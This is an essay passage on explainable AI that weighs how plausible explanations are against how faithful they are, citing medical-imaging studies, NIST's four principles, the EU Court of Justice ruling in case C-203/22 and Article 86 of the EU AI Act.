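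Meske and colleagues separate five properties of an explanation. *Plausibility* is whether it makes sense to the user, and *fidelity* is whether it matches the evidence it is meant to represent. *Truthfulness* is whether it is factually correct, *domain validity* is whether it agrees with accepted professional knowledge, and *actionability* is whether it supports a responsible decision. They write that plausibility can't replace the other properties and isn't even required, because a good explanation may at first seem implausible to someone whose beliefs it challenges.

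They also say that a simplified explanation can leave out steps and minor factors, or give a coarser description of the model if it is labelled as such, but must never include a reason that the model's decision doesn't support. By this standard, "because of the opacity" is an unacceptable explanation of the X-ray classifier's score of 0.924, because the opacity hardly affected the score. It would be acceptable in a separate explanation of why a doctor might suspect pneumonia. A hospital that used both explanations would have to label them clearly, or doctors would mistake the medical argument for a description of the classifier.

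The evidence that practitioners don't need to know about the model is thin. Meske and colleagues report that none of the nursing staff in their study wanted to understand how an algorithm worked, but there were only six of them. People can also be harmed by a faulty model even if they never ask how it works. One of the AI experts in the same study worried that explanations become riskier as they move away from the model's own numbers, because nobody can trace where the information came from.

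### The case against

Jin, Li and Hamarneh recommend that developers stop using plausibility to choose or train explanation methods. They compare an explanation method to a telescope, which astronomers judge by whether it shows what is in the sky, not by whether they like the view. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) also objects to this use of plausibility, because what people already know is independent of the model.

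Developers can respond to a low plausibility score by changing the model or only its explanations. Suppose the X-ray classifier's heat maps score badly because they highlight the scanner mark. The developers could cover the marks and retrain the classifier until it relied on the lungs, and the maps would score better because the model had improved. Jin, Li and Hamarneh accept that rewarding plausibility can be useful in this way. But the developers could also leave the classifier alone and switch to an explanation method that highlights the lungs. The score would rise just as much, but the classifier would still rely on the mark, and people would be less likely to notice.

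Another danger is a plausible explanation of a wrong answer, which Jin, Li and Hamarneh call a *misleading explanation*. They reanalysed a study in which 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours from 25 MRI scans each, first alone and then with a model's suggestion and a heat map. The surgeons rated how closely each map matched their own judgment, from 0 to 10. The average was 6.45 for the 649 decisions that agreed with the model and 3.82 for the 95 that didn't. This fits the idea that plausible maps persuade doctors, and the pattern remained after adjustment for how easy each scan was. But some of the difference may have arisen because surgeons who had already rejected the model's grade also marked down its map.

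Their other analysis compared 16 explanation methods on the same brain-tumour models. Methods whose maps were more plausible on average also produced more misleading explanations. This is partly true by definition, because if a method makes all its maps more plausible without changing the model, the maps for wrong answers become more plausible too. The maps for right answers also become more plausible, and the analysis doesn't show which effect would matter more to doctors' decisions.

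Jin, Li and Hamarneh propose measuring plausibility but rewarding a method only if its explanations are more plausible when the model is right. In earlier work on brain tumours, they found correlations of only about 0.3 to 0.4 between plausibility and the quality of the model's decisions. Their proposal suits a doctor deciding whether to accept an answer, but it wouldn't help an engineer much. A classifier that relied on scanner marks could still be right most of the time, and an explanation method could earn a high score by highlighting lungs whenever the classifier was right.

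The two sides are closer than they seem, because Jin, Li and Hamarneh don't dispute that clinicians need explanations in terms they can use. It is a mistake to combine an explanation's accuracy about the model and its agreement with experts in one score, or to measure only the agreement. If developers first establish that several methods are about equally accurate, they can reasonably let clinicians choose the one they find easiest to use.

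### Unbelievable explanations as alarms

An accurate explanation that no expert believes can alert people to a problem with the model. When a doctor reads "because of the scanner mark", she has good reason to ask someone to check the classifier. She would not have had that reason if the explanation had been adjusted to suit her.

*Towards Transparent AI* (2025) notes, however, that an unreasonable explanation may come from a fault in the explanation method instead of the model. Methods can also miss a model's faults. Jin, Li and Hamarneh cite tests on five image-classification tasks in which explanation methods only sometimes revealed that a model was relying on an irrelevant feature. In another test, on models that looked for enlarged hearts in chest X-rays, only two of six methods did well at this. Even when an explanation does reveal a fault, clinicians may see the sign and not know what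 it means, as the study of biased models with heat maps showed.

An odd explanation is therefore a reason to investigate, not proof of a fault. An engineer can erase the scanner mark and see whether the classifier's estimate falls. If it does, the classifier is at fault, and if it doesn't, the explanation probably is. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) similarly recommends treating explanations as black boxes too, unless the method that produces them comes with guarantees for the task at hand. Without such guarantees, explanations can still be useful, but people shouldn't trust them or use them to justify a decision.

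The medical-imaging framework by Lago and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration, which is not agency policy, assesses explanations on several criteria instead of giving them a single score. These are plausibility, fidelity, consistency (whether explanations stay the same when the image barely changes) and usefulness to clinicians. But the framework checks plausibility before fidelity, so a developer who followed the order strictly would discard the scanner-mark explanation before finding out that it was accurate.

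Their demonstration couldn't have exposed this problem. They tested two kinds of heat map, Ablation CAM and Eigen CAM, on 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contained a lesion, using a model trained to find lesions. Ablation CAM did better on both plausibility and fidelity, so the order of the checks made no difference. The order would matter for a model that relied on text in the corner of the image. Checking fidelity first would solve the problem, because an explanation with high fidelity and low plausibility would then lead developers to examine the model.

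### NIST's four principles

In the United States, the standards agency NIST has published principles that clearly separate understandable explanations from accurate ones. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, propose them for systems that are meant or required to be explainable:

- *Explanation*: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
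- *Meaningful*: the people it is intended for can understand the explanation.
- *Explanation accuracy*: the explanation correctly reflects why the system produced the output, or how it works.
- *Knowledge limits*: the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

Phillips and colleagues state that a system can satisfy the first two of their four principles, explanation and meaningfulness, without giving a correct explanation. The X-ray classifier could do so by answering "because of the opacity", which doctors understand, but it would fail the principle of explanation accuracy. An organisation that adopted only the first two principles could therefore accept an intelligible but inaccurate explanation, although such an explanation wouldn't satisfy all four.

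The principles allow simple explanations. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a neuroscientist who describes a finding in detail to a colleague and more briefly to a student or to her parents. The principles don't specify how much a simple explanation can leave out before it becomes inaccurate. The rule from Meske and colleagues against asserting unsupported reasons would help here. The principles are also not legally binding.

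### The EU Court of Justice on automated decisions

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people subject to certain fully automated decisions ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU Court of Justice explained what this means on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she couldn't afford it. She wanted to know how the check had reached this result.

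The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. A complicated formula or a description of every step would not be enough, even if accurate, because she couldn't be expected to understand it.

An intelligible but inaccurate explanation should fail too, because it wouldn't describe the procedure the company actually applied. The purpose of the right supports this reading. The Court connected it with people's right to express their view and contest the decision, and a customer given a false reason will contest the wrong thing.

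The judgment leaves more room for selective explanations. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have changed the result. Suppose a credit model rejected a customer but would have accepted her if she had earned €200 more a month or lived in a different postcode. The company could mention only her income. That explanation would be true and easy to understand, but it would hide the role of her postcode, the factor she would be most likely to challenge.

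A court or regulator may be able to check whether an explanation is accurate when the customer can't. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the customer can see. The authority or court can then compare the explanation with the system.

### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

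Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness or job applications. Unlike the GDPR right, it also applies when a person makes the final decision. If such a decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

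The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date. According to the *National Law Review*, amendments known as the Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems. For the kinds of system that Article 86 covers, those duties now start on 2 December 2027. It is less clear whether the right to an explanation was also postponed. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the main duties, so a lawyer could argue that it has applied since August 2026. But the right depends on the Act's classification of systems as high-risk, and people can rely on it with confidence only from December 2027.

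An intelligible but inaccurate explanation probably wouldn't satisfy Article 86. The article doesn't use the word "accurate", but an employer that names the wrong main elements of a decision hasn't explained the main elements, however clearly it writes. The Court's reading of "meaningful information" in the GDPR supports the same conclusion. Article 86 is still less explicit about accuracy than NIST's third principle.

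It may be easier to satisfy Article 86 with a true explanation that reveals little about the model. Suppose a bank tells a customer that a computer gave her a credit score of 540, that a loan officer reviewed it, and that the bank refuses anyone below 600. This describes the system's role and arguably the main elements of the decision, but not why her score was 540. The bank may not know why if it bought the system from another company and has only that company's explanations.

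French law is more specific about decisions by public bodies. Since 2016, people have been able to ask which data and parameters an algorithm used in a decision about them and, where appropriate, how it weighted the parameters in their case. An authority can't meet this requirement with a plausible story, because anyone with access to the system can compare the reported weights with those the algorithm used.
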